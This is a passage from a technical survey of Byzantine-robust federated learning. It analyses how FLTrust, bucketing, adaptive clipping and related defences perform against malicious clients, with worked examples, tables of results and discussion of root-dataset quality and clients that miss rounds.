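| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

FLTrust's error under attack was never more than 0.04 above that of FedAvg without an attack. Its lead over the baseline rules was largest on CIFAR-10, where the lowest worst-case error among them was 0.72. Krum and the trimmed mean performed badly even though the server gave them the exact number of malicious clients.

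Other researchers later obtained similar results on MNIST with IID data. In *FLGuard* (2024), FLTrust's accuracy was 96.0% without an attack and between 92.9% and 95.5% in twelve attack settings, while accuracy with the trimmed mean fell as low as 86.7%.

FLTrust also stopped the scaled backdoor, which caused the chosen error on at most 3% of trigger examples in any dataset. With FedAvg, the attack succeeded on all trigger examples in four datasets. With the trimmed mean and the median, it succeeded on 96% of them in CIFAR-10. Krum did nearly as well as FLTrust, keeping the attack's success rate to at most 7%, but its error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 0.44.

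The setup favoured FLTrust because the researchers drew the root dataset at random from the clients' clean training data, before dividing that data, so it matched the overall distribution. FLTrust can fail when the root data is heavily skewed towards one class.

The tests were also simpler than many deployments, because every client took part in every round and took only one local step before sending its update. FedAvg normally uses many local steps, which can move clients' models in different directions when their data is heterogeneous, and this would change the trust scores. The experiments show little about how FLTrust performs with long local training or when only some clients take part in each round.

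Within these limits, FLTrust needed no more communication than FedAvg. On MNIST-0.5, its training error under attack fell as quickly as FedAvg's did without an attack. Its error also stayed low with 50 to 400 clients, 20% of them malicious.

### The authors' adaptive attack

An attacker who knows that the server uses FLTrust can design updates for it. Cao and colleagues tested this with the general framework of Fang and colleagues, which had also produced the Krum and Trim attacks. The attacker has full knowledge, including the server update. In each round it tries to maximise

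$$s^{\top}(g - g')$$

where $g$ is the aggregate without the attack, $g'$ is the aggregate with it, and $s$ contains the sign of each entry of $g$. As in those two attacks, the aim is to push the aggregate backwards, but the calculation now includes FLTrust's scores and rescaling, so the attacker has to balance harmful directions against lost weight.

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack raised FLTrust's error from 0.18 to 0.20. On all six datasets, the error was the same to two decimals as under the Trim attack. The adaptive attack starts its search from the Trim attack's updates, and with a representative root dataset the search added no measurable damage. FLTrust may leave an attacker little room to improve on those updates in a single round, or the search may have missed stronger ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and researchers have since published several.

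The attack's objective is also narrow. It measures the change in one round, whereas a time-coupled attack would be designed to cause damage over many. It weights every parameter's movement equally, whatever the effect on test error, and does not include planting a backdoor. Resistance to this attack is therefore not evidence that FLTrust resists every attacker who knows the defence.

#### How many malicious clients FLTrust withstood

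Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on MNIST-0.5 with up to 95% malicious clients. They report that its error stayed close to that of FedAvg under no attack when up to 90% of clients were malicious, and that scaled backdoors almost never succeeded, even at 95%. By comparison, Krum failed under the Krum attack with 10% malicious clients, and the trimmed mean and the median had errors above 0.85 at 40%.

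The paper gives conflicting figures for the adaptive attack. One passage includes it in the 90% claim for MNIST-0.5, while another gives the limit on that dataset as "over 40%". The second passage covers all six datasets:

| Dataset | Malicious share withstood under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | Over 60% |
| MNIST-0.5 | Over 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 60% |
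| HAR | Up to 40% |
| CH-MNIST | Over 40% |

The experiments therefore support the 90% figure only for the older attacks on MNIST-0.5. Against the adaptive attack, they support a limit of about 40% across all six datasets, and only when the root dataset is representative.

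## Collecting the root dataset for FLTrust and checking its quality

In its first evaluation, FLTrust did well with root data drawn from the same pool as the clients' data. In a deployment, someone has to produce the root dataset without seeing the clients' data, so the two may not match. A moderate mismatch can leave FLTrust open to attack, and a severe one can stop the model from learning even when every client is honest.

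### Who collects the data

Cao and colleagues suggest two ways to get clean examples. A company can ask its employees to generate them, as Google did for its keyboard, or pay workers to label them, for example by entering the digit that each image shows. Keyboard data needs no labelling because the right answer is the word that the employee typed next, but labelling the tissue images in CH-MNIST takes medical training.

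*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes another defence that needs the same kind of root dataset, and lists further sources for it: relevant samples already on the server, data the institution owns, and samples that people give with explicit consent and staff verify by hand.

Each source has its own bias. Employees may write differently from the keyboard's users, and a hospital's archive reflects its own patients. Careful labelling removes wrong labels but doesn't correct a biased choice of examples.

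### How many examples are enough

Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST-0.5, sampling at random from the overall training data. With the default of 100 examples, FLTrust withstood every attack in the test, and larger root datasets improved the results only slightly.

This test had ten classes of roughly equal size, so a random sample of 100 held about ten examples of each. Tasks with rare categories need a larger sample. If a category makes up 1% of the clients' data, a random sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses it 5% of the time. When the sample misses a category, the server update reflects nothing about it, and a client whose data comes mainly from that category may get a low trust score.

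Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, ran a similar test on a related method, Grad-BANT. Like FLTrust, Grad-BANT scores clients by their agreement with a gradient from trusted data, but it smooths each client's weight over rounds and compresses the messages. They trained for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 with IID data, and 60% of the clients flipped their labels.

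| Trusted images | Best accuracy in any round | Accuracy in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.844 | 0.683 |
| 500 | 0.841 | 0.674 |
| 1,000 | 0.839 | 0.622 |
| 1,500 | 0.840 | 0.835 |
| 2,000 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| 1,500, in greyscale | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| 1,500, strongly distorted | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| 1,500, from 5 of the 10 classes | 0.828 | 0.636 |
| 1,500, from 2 of the 10 classes | 0.160 | 0.102 |

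The best accuracy hardly depended on dataset size, but with 1,000 images or fewer the model had lost 16 to 22 points by the last round. A server can keep the best model only if it has other labelled data to identify it. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust ended with an error of at most 0.20 under attack with 100 root examples, so the instability may be specific to Grad-BANT, and these figures don't show that FLTrust needs more than 1,000 examples.

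In the same paper, a model trained only on the trusted images reached an accuracy of at most 0.29 with 100 images and 0.61 with 1,500. A dataset far too small to train a good model can therefore still help a server distinguish honest clients from malicious ones.

### Root data skewed towards one class

Cao and colleagues also tested root datasets in which one class was too common. They took a set share of the 100 examples from that class and the rest at random from the other classes. With ten classes, a share of 0.1 is representative. At 0.8, the other nine classes have about two examples each. The table gives FLTrust's test error on CIFAR-10. In the attack columns, 20% of clients are malicious.

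| Share from one class | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a share of 0.8, FLTrust fails even without an attack, so an operator would notice the problem early. A share of 0.6 is more dangerous because the error without an attack is only 0.03 higher than with representative data. The operator would not notice the problem until an attacker raised the error to 0.68.

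The other datasets follow the same pattern. Each cell below gives the error without an attack, followed by the highest error under the four attacks in the previous table.

| Dataset | Share 0.4 | Share 0.6 | Share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.90 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 |
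| HAR | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 |

FLTrust tolerates the skew well on all six datasets up to a share of 0.4. At 0.8, on each dataset, at least one attack ruins the model, although five of the six models appear to work well without an attack.

When the root data is skewed, other attacks can do more damage than the adaptive attack. On MNIST-0.1 at a share of 0.6, the adaptive attack raised the error to 0.12, while the Krum attack, designed for a different rule, raised it to 0.89. Resistance to the adaptive attack with skewed root data is therefore weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

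#### An independent test

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) repeated the bias test on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records with 100 classes. In its attack, 20% of the clients were malicious, and each worked alone.

| Share from one class | Accuracy without attack (%) | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 68.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.7 | 61.9 | 14.8 |
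| 0.9 | 60.2 | 17.1 |

Accuracy under attack fell from about 65% to 43%, a much gentler decline than on CIFAR-10. If the test used the paper's usual 100 root examples, at least 89 of the 100 classes had no example at a share of 0.9, yet the model classified most records correctly without an attack. The thresholds from CIFAR-10 therefore don't apply to other tasks. The test also lacks a representative baseline, because even a share of 0.1 is ten times too high for a representative sample of 100 classes.

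### Why skewed data helps an attacker

If the server trains mostly on one class, its update mainly makes the model predict that class more often. Clients with data from other classes push the model in other directions, so their trust scores fall, some to zero. With these scores lower, malicious clients can gain more influence over the global model by sending updates that follow the server's skewed direction.

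Suppose skewed root data turns the server update in the example round from (1,0) to (0.6, −0.8), and M sends (0, −1).

| Client | Direction | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Honest B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Honest C | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Honest D | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Malicious M | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.8 |

With the representative server update, M gets no weight. With the skewed server update, A and D get no weight, and M gets about a third of the total. The aggregate is then (0.58, −0.58), while the honest mean is (1.05, 0.2).

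When all root examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts this class fits them perfectly. The server update then shrinks towards zero, and training stops at a useless model. This would explain why, without an attack, the error at a share of 1.0 was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the error at that share was 0.34 when the digits were spread evenly over the clients and 0.80 when they were not. This is consistent with the same explanation, because updates from clients with an even mix of digits are less likely to point away from the server update.

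### Checking the data against the clients'

The server can't compare the root dataset with the clients' data directly. The simplest check an operator can make is whether every class appears in roughly the proportion the operator expects among the clients. Missing classes did far more damage than a change in the images' appearance in the Grad-BANT test, where images from only two classes were useless but 1,500 greyscale images worked almost as well as colour ones.

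Accuracy on held-out root examples is a poor check, because they share the root dataset's bias. If 80% of them belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class scores 80% on them, but only 10% on client data with ten equally common classes.

A pilot run with a few clients that the operator already trusts gives better evidence. Shestakov and colleagues state a condition that shows what to measure. Let $f$ be the average loss over honest clients and $f_0$ the loss on the trusted data. Their theorem requires, for every model $x$,

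$$\lVert \nabla f_0(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le \eta_0 + \eta_1 \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2, \qquad \eta_1 < 1$$

If $\eta_0 = 0$, the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart wherever the true gradient is not zero. A positive $\eta_0$ allows a mismatch that does not shrink as training converges. Without compression, it adds $2\eta_0/(1-\eta_1)$ to the bound on the average squared length of the true gradient, and further rounds do not remove this term. With $\eta_1 = 0.5$, the term is $4\eta_0$.

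The theorem covers Grad-BANT, not FLTrust, but comparing the server's gradient with the trusted clients' average is useful for both. The operator can do this at several stages of training in the pilot, using large batches so that noise doesn't hide a mismatch. If many of these clients get a trust score of zero early in training, the operator should suspect the root dataset. Once unknown clients take part, an attack could also produce the same pattern, and the operator can't distinguish the two causes by the scores alone.

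### Poisoned root data

FLTrust requires a clean root dataset, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be robust to a poisoned one. They say the dataset could be poisoned if it includes examples from the internet that an attacker planted, or if an insider alters the data. They did not test either case.

If poisoned labels reverse the server update in the example round to (−1,0), all four honest clients have negative similarities and score zero. Only M, with its original message of (−29, 40), gets a positive score, 0.59, so the aggregate points in M's direction and has the length of the server update. An attacker who controls the root data and one client can therefore do more damage than one who controls many clients.

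An insider could also add only a few examples with a backdoor trigger to the root dataset. The server update would then point partly in the same direction as updates from malicious clients that train the same backdoor, while the model's accuracy on ordinary data might barely change.

An insider can poison a root dataset of 100 examples by altering only some of them, but the dataset is also small enough for a second person to check in full. Having employees make the dataset, as Cao and colleagues recommend, removes the risk from the internet but not the risk from an insider. The insider risk would be smaller if two people labelled each example independently and every later change were recorded.

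### The objection that the server has no such data

Several researchers doubt that a server can have a suitable root dataset. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) say this assumption is often impractical because the server can hardly know how the clients' data is distributed, and that holding such data may infringe privacy. Fang also co-wrote FLTrust. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) argues that a root dataset is hard to obtain in a large distributed system. Mouri and colleagues argue that having one violates the federated learning principle that the server must not store client data.

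The privacy objection is weak when employees or paid workers create the examples. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* points out that a root dataset is not a central collection of the clients' private data. Cao and colleagues answer the cost objection by noting that 100 examples are often affordable.

Neither reply shows that the easily collected examples will be representative. The bias tests suggest that FLTrust can tolerate a moderate error in class proportions. That tolerance is enough for a task such as digit recognition, but it may not be enough for fraud detection or rare diseases, where employees can't invent realistic cases and clients must keep the real ones private.

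### Methods that change or replace the root dataset

#### A loss test, or a trusted client as server

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) tests the clients' models on trusted data instead of checking the directions of their updates. The server computes each model's loss on its data, splits the losses into a low and a high group, and averages only the models in the low group. The method doesn't require the number of malicious clients as an input. If the server has no data, an honest client can take over its role and use its own data.

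Their theoretical argument is simple when the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. That loss is no higher than any honest model's. If the loss on the trusted data is within $\delta$ of the true loss for every possible model, the chosen model's true loss is at most $2\delta$ above the honest models' average true loss, whatever the malicious clients send. The argument doesn't directly cover the version they tested, which averages a group of models.

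In the tests, five of ten clients became malicious at round 15 of 50. With the loss test, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.0% without an attack and 64.9% to 65.5% under label flipping, sign flipping and noise. Accuracy with plain averaging fell to between 1.9% and 31.8%. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, did equally well as the loss test on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST with label flipping it reached only 49.8%, compared with 98.4% for the loss test.

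These results come from favourable conditions. The data was IID, every client took part in every round, and the trusted examples came from the official test set. By the sizes given in the paper, the server had 4,000 to 5,000 trusted examples, at least 40 times FLTrust's default. Kritharakis and colleagues didn't compare their method with FLTrust and didn't test backdoors, which a loss test on clean data could easily miss.

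Like FLTrust, Grad-BANT uses a directional test and needs trusted data. With half-size messages on CIFAR-10, its best accuracy was 0.910 without an attack, 0.862 when 60% of clients flipped labels and 0.827 when 70% used inner-product manipulation. Its best accuracy was only 0.539 when 60% of clients used the "a little is enough" attack, so a good reference gradient is not enough to protect against small, consistent shifts.

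#### Several sources of trust

Cao and colleagues suggested, as future work, splitting the root dataset into subsets with different levels of trust and giving the more trusted subsets more influence. This approach could limit the damage from one poisoned source if the operator ranks the sources correctly.

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) instead moves the trust calculation from the central server to fog nodes, which are intermediate servers close to the clients. Each node handles a group of clients with similar data, so its reference doesn't have to fit every client. Rassou and Gonzalez report an improvement of more than 50% over FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under the Krum and Trim attacks. However, the source of trust has to be protected at more points.

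#### A public benchmark

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) replaces the private root dataset with a public validation set, on which participants evaluate each other's work. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, privacy noise and 20% of clients reversing their gradients, it reached 72.6% accuracy, against 73.1% for FLTrust. This suggests that a defence can withstand a simple attack even if its reference data is public. But an attacker who adapts to the defence can download the public data and check in advance which updates would score well on it.

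#### Synthetic updates instead of data

FoundationFL, by Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, needs no server data. It makes the set of updates more uniform, then applies a well-known aggregation rule.

1. For each parameter, the server finds the largest and the smallest value that any client sent. These values form two extreme vectors.
2. Each client's score is the distance from its update to the nearer of the two extreme vectors.
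3. The server picks the update with the highest score and adds several copies of it to the clients' updates.
4. It combines them all with the trimmed mean or the median.

The paper reports that its method outperforms existing defences on six datasets and against twelve attacks. The method assumes that most clients are honest, so it does not replace FLTrust where a majority may be malicious.

The selection step can also pick a poisoned update, because an update that is extremely low in one parameter and extremely high in another is far from both extreme vectors. In the example round, if M sends (−39, 40) instead of (−29, 40), its score is 40.6, above the best honest score, C's 40.0. The server then copies M's update, and with four copies the median of all nine updates equals M's update. The plain median of the original five would have been (0.8, 0.6). The paper's threat model gives the attacker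 the aggregation rule and all clients' updates, which is enough to find such an update.

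## When honest clients differ, drop out or change

FLTrust needs the server to supply a root dataset, but all three defences also depend on the honest clients. Most published guarantees assume that these clients have similar data, take part in every round and stay honest throughout. The defences differ in how they handle failures of these assumptions, and in how they handle cases where the server can't see individual messages.

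### Disagreement that no rule can remove

In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that heterogeneous data sets a floor on the error of every defence that learns only from the clients' messages. Let $\delta$ be the malicious fraction, $f$ the average loss of the honest clients, and $\zeta^2$ a bound on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. For any algorithm there is a problem with smooth, strongly convex losses on which its final model $\hat{x}$ satisfies

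$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f(\hat{x}) \rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2)$$

This bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so longer training doesn't help. Worker momentum doesn't help either. It overcomes the lower bound for memoryless rules by averaging out batch noise over rounds, but updates from a client with unusual data differ from the others in the same way every round, so averaging doesn't remove the difference.

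In a simple example, ten clients train a model with one parameter, $x$. Each client's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(x-c)^2$, with $c = 0$ for nine of them and $c = 10$ for the tenth. If the tenth client is honest, the best model is the mean, 1. If it is malicious and only imitating an honest client with such data, the best model is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in either case. When the tenth client is honest, $\zeta^2 = 9$ and the squared gradient at 0.5 is 0.25, which is about $0.28\,\delta\zeta^2$ for $\delta = 0.1$.

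Heterogeneity also lowers the share of malicious clients that any method can withstand. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) replaces $\zeta^2$ with $G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$, a measure of heterogeneity that can grow with the true gradient. Under this measure, robustness is impossible unless $\delta < 1/(2+B^2)$. For $B^2 = 3$ the limit is 20%, well below the usual 50%.

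The one exception is a model large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. All honest gradients then shrink to zero together, so an attacker stands out increasingly as training settles. This is the case $G = 0$, for which Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is the constant of the aggregation rule. For centered clipping, $c = 4000$, so with 10% malicious clients $B^2$ must be below 1/24,000. The result explains why large models may do better than the lower bound suggests, but its condition is too strict to give an operator of centered clipping any usable assurance.

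The same conflict arises when choosing RSA's penalty weight. FLTrust uses root data, which the lower bound does not take into account. In the example, root data with its optimum at 1 would show the server that the tenth client's data matters, but biased root data with its optimum at 0 would lead the server to the wrong answer.

### Bucketing: averaging small groups first

Karimireddy and colleagues designed bucketing to improve aggregation rules that rely on finding a typical client. In each round the server divides the clients' vectors at random into groups of $s$, averages each group, and passes the averages to an ordinary aggregation rule. If the groups contain only honest clients, the expected squared distance between two averages is $1/s$ of that between two single vectors. However, one malicious vector corrupts the average of its whole group, so the malicious share of the rule's inputs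 can rise by a factor of $s$.

Two random draws from the example round, with $s = 2$, show both effects. The honest mean is (1.05, 0.2), and the coordinate-wise median without bucketing is 0.47 from it.

| Groups | Group averages | Median of the averages | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B; C and D; M | (0.8, 0), (1.3, 0.4), (−29, 40) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.32 |
| A and M; B and C; D | (−14.1, 20.3), (1.4, −0.3), (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.75 |

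The first draw improves the result, and the second makes it worse. Over many rounds, random grouping at least keeps the median from discarding the same client's update every time.

Centered clipping gains less from bucketing because it already uses every client's vector. With the first draw, a reference point of (1, 0) and $\tau = 1$, bucketing increases the aggregate's distance from the honest mean from 0.18 to 0.30. M is now one of three vectors instead of one of five, so it moves the aggregate by $\tau/3$. An operator who adds bucketing should also reduce the radius, since the honest averages are closer together by a factor of about $\sqrt{s}$.

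Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing with $s = 2$ on MNIST split among clients by digit, once with imbalanced classes and no attacker, and once under the mimic attack. In that attack, 5 of 25 clients copy the same honest client, so its data counts six times. The figures are test accuracy (%).

| Rule | Imbalanced data | Same, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
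| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing greatly improved the median and the geometric median but added only about one point to centered clipping. The plain average did best under the mimic attack, which harms only rules that favour tight clusters. The high scores of centered clipping therefore show that it behaves much like an average on heterogeneous data, but they are little evidence of how well it would resist an attack that defeats the average.

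In another test, with 53 clients and inner-product manipulation, centered clipping with groups of two still worked when almost a quarter of the clients were malicious. For the rules it covers, however, the theory sets the group size $s$ to the largest malicious share that the rule tolerates, divided by the actual share. Centered clipping is proven to work only when up to 10% of clients are malicious, so applying this formula to it would permit groups of two only if the actual share is at most 5%.

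*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that random groups offer no worst-case guarantee, because an unlucky draw can group similar clients together and leave the averages as far apart as before. An attacker can save its strongest messages for such rounds. The paper instead proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of the vectors closest to it. This gives a guarantee for every round, but the server has to compare all pairs of clients, so the computation grows with $n^2$ instead of $n$.

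### Why a fixed clipping radius can fail

A fixed clipping radius doesn't adjust as the honest clients' vectors move closer together or further apart during training. If the radius is still large once those vectors are close together, it leaves room for an attack.

The resulting error is easy to calculate. Suppose all honest clients send exactly the same vector, and $q$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and pull in one direction with full force. The aggregate settles where the two pulls balance, at a distance from the honest vector of

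$$\frac{q\tau}{n-q}$$

With 20% malicious clients, the error is a quarter of the radius, even though the honest clients agree perfectly. A radius that shrank as the honest clients' updates got closer together would remove this error. The error is also why a large model's ability to fit every client doesn't help centered clipping with a fixed radius.

Allouah and colleagues prove a similar result for a simpler form of clipping, which measures distance from zero rather than from the last aggregate. The server shortens every vector longer than a fixed threshold $C$ to length $C$, then applies a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. If all honest vectors are equal and have length 10, and $C = 2$, the result has a length of at most 2. The error is then at least 8 even though the honest vectors have no spread, so no guarantee that bounds the error by their spread can hold. In a test on very heterogeneous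 MNIST data with ten honest and three malicious clients, a threshold of 2 stopped sign flipping but failed completely under label flipping.

Their remedy, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), chooses the threshold anew in each round from the vectors themselves. For $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ may be malicious:

1. The server sorts the vectors by length and calculates $k = \lfloor 2f(n-f)/n \rfloor$.
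2. It shortens the $k$ longest vectors to the length of the next longest.
3. It passes all the vectors to the aggregation rule.

If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, $k$ is at least $f$. The $k+1$ longest vectors therefore include at least one from an honest client, so the threshold never exceeds the length of the longest honest vector. In the example round, $k = 1$, and the server shortens M's vector from 49.4 to 2, the length of C's vector. ARC needs no radius, but it needs the assumed number of malicious clients, and it often shortens some honest vectors too.

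Allouah and colleagues tested the rules on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client out of 17. They recorded the best accuracy in each run and took the lowest of these figures over five attacks. They used nearest-neighbour mixing with every rule.

| Rule | Heterogeneous, no clipping | Heterogeneous, ARC | More heterogeneous, no clipping | More heterogeneous, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
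| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

Without an attacker or a defence, accuracy was 76.5% on the first division of the data and 70% on the second. ARC therefore recovered much of the loss, but a single attacker still lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points. The improvement also depends on the model starting with normal parameters. When its initial parameters were multiplied by five on MNIST, accuracy with ARC fell to about 10%, as it did without clipping.

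These tests support adaptive thresholds in general, but they did not include centered clipping. An operator could apply the same rule to distances from the reference point, which would give $\tau = 1$ in the example round, but this would need its own test. RSA has the same problem as a fixed threshold because $\lambda$ stays constant while the honest gradients change. FLTrust avoids it because the server update sets a new length in every round.

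### Clients that miss rounds

Phones run out of battery or lose their connection, and a server with millions of clients contacts only a few at a time. With this partial participation, a small sample may contain mostly malicious clients, and a client that returns after a long absence may send outdated information.

#### Samples with too many malicious clients

The chance of drawing a bad sample depends heavily on the sample's size. The table assumes that 20% of a very large population is malicious and that the server draws clients at random.

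| Clients per round | Rounds in which half or more are malicious | Chance of at least one such round in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | Almost certain |
| 20 | 0.26% | 93% |
| 30 | 0.023% | 21% |
| 50 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

Sampling more clients per round is the simplest protection against drawing too many malicious ones, if the operator can handle the extra communication. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) analyses FedAvg with a robust rule in place of the average and derives a sample size sufficient for its guarantee. Keeping malicious clients below half of the sample is not enough for the centered clipping proof, which covers at most 10% malicious clients in the round.

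*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* tested centered clipping with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, each client had a 10% chance of taking part in each round. At this rate, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds, and there is about a 90% chance that this happens at least once in the first 30 rounds. Centered clipping collapsed in the first epoch, with or without worker momentum.

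The experiment shows that sampling can ruin centered clipping, but it tested only one setting, a radius of 10 with three iterations. At that setting, the aggregate could move by up to 30 in a round without honest clients. A smaller radius with one iteration would have limited the damage. On MNIST, with 50% participation, the plots for these two methods end at the first round with a malicious majority, so they don't show how much harm that round did. The momentum parameter was 0.9, which in the paper's formula is the weight of the newest gradient, so the clients may have kept very little of their earlier gradients.

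FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority in each round, but its guaranteed progress disappears in any round whose sample contains no honest client.

#### Outdated models and momentum

FLTrust doesn't require clients to store anything between rounds, so a client can take part once and never return. RSA and centered clipping rely on what each client has stored from earlier rounds.

In RSA, a returning client still has the model from the last round it took part in. Suppose the server's parameter has risen from 0 to 1 while a client with a value of 0.2 was away. The client now pulls the server's parameter down by $\alpha\lambda$, the most one client can move it in a round, even if its data favour a value of 3. This cap limits the harm, but many clients returning at once could slow training until their models catch up.

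Starting again from the server's model would avoid this but would change the method. After one step from $x_0$, the difference $x_i - x_0$ is the negative gradient times the step size. The server would receive only the sign of a single gradient, and the signs would no longer reflect its size over time. The method would essentially become SignSGD, which failed on heterogeneous data in Zhu and Ling's tests. Li and colleagues designed RSA for clients that send a message in every round, and their theorems do not cover missed rounds.

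Centered clipping depends on clients taking part often enough to build up useful momentum. With $\beta = 0.99$, a client that takes part in every tenth round needs about 1,000 rounds to collect the 100 or so gradients in its average, and by then the oldest of them come from a model about 1,000 rounds old. A phone that takes part only once builds up no momentum. Longer local training can replace some of this momentum. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* notes that an update after $K$ local steps is approximately an average of $K$ gradients and so has less noise. But $K$ local steps reduce the noise only by a fixed factor, and on heterogeneous data they also let the clients' models drift apart.

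#### Two repairs

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* proposes that the server store the latest momentum vector of every client and aggregate all of them in every round, including those of absent clients. If each client takes part with probability $p$, its stored vector changes as follows:

$$m_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\alpha p)\,m_i + \alpha\, g_i & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part} \\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

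Here $g_i$ is the new gradient and $\alpha$ is its weight. With $\alpha = p = 0.1$, an absent client's vector fades by 1% per round. The malicious share of the stored vectors equals the malicious share of the whole population, even if every client in the current sample is malicious. This method, DeMoA, had the best final accuracy in most tests, although it did poorly with some aggregation rules.

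The repair is more practical for a group of hospitals than for a large population of phones, because it stores one vector per client. For a ResNet-18 network, which has about 11 million parameters, each vector takes about 45 megabytes, so a million clients would need about 45 terabytes. The guarantee also requires every client to take part in the first round.

The guarantee also holds only for very few attackers. In an example with a typical constant of $c = 10$, the largest permitted malicious fraction is $1/(600(1-p))$, which is one client in 540 for $p = 0.1$. The paper calls this condition mild because it hardly tightens as participation falls, but the experiments had 20% malicious clients, about a hundred times the limit. The paper leaves attacks that target the stored vectors to future work.

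Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, accept that some samples of clients will be bad and limit the damage. In most rounds, each sampled client sends only the change in its gradient since the last model, and the server clips that change to a multiple of the distance the model has just moved. The clipping radius therefore shrinks as training settles. Even if every sampled client is malicious, they can change the server's gradient estimate only slightly.

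The server occasionally draws a larger sample and asks for gradients over the clients' full datasets, which takes a lot of computation for neural networks. Malinovsky and colleagues therefore suggest a version with momentum, but give no proof for it. In the tests in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, this version withstood the malicious majorities but was less accurate than DeMoA, and on heterogeneous data it was unstable and sometimes failed.

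### Attackers that switch clients or register new ones

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that even worker momentum cannot guarantee convergence if the set of malicious clients changes in every round. In the earlier example with 1,000 clients, an attacker that could switch clients freely would spread the extreme gradients over all of them, and the clients' histories would no longer reveal the attack.

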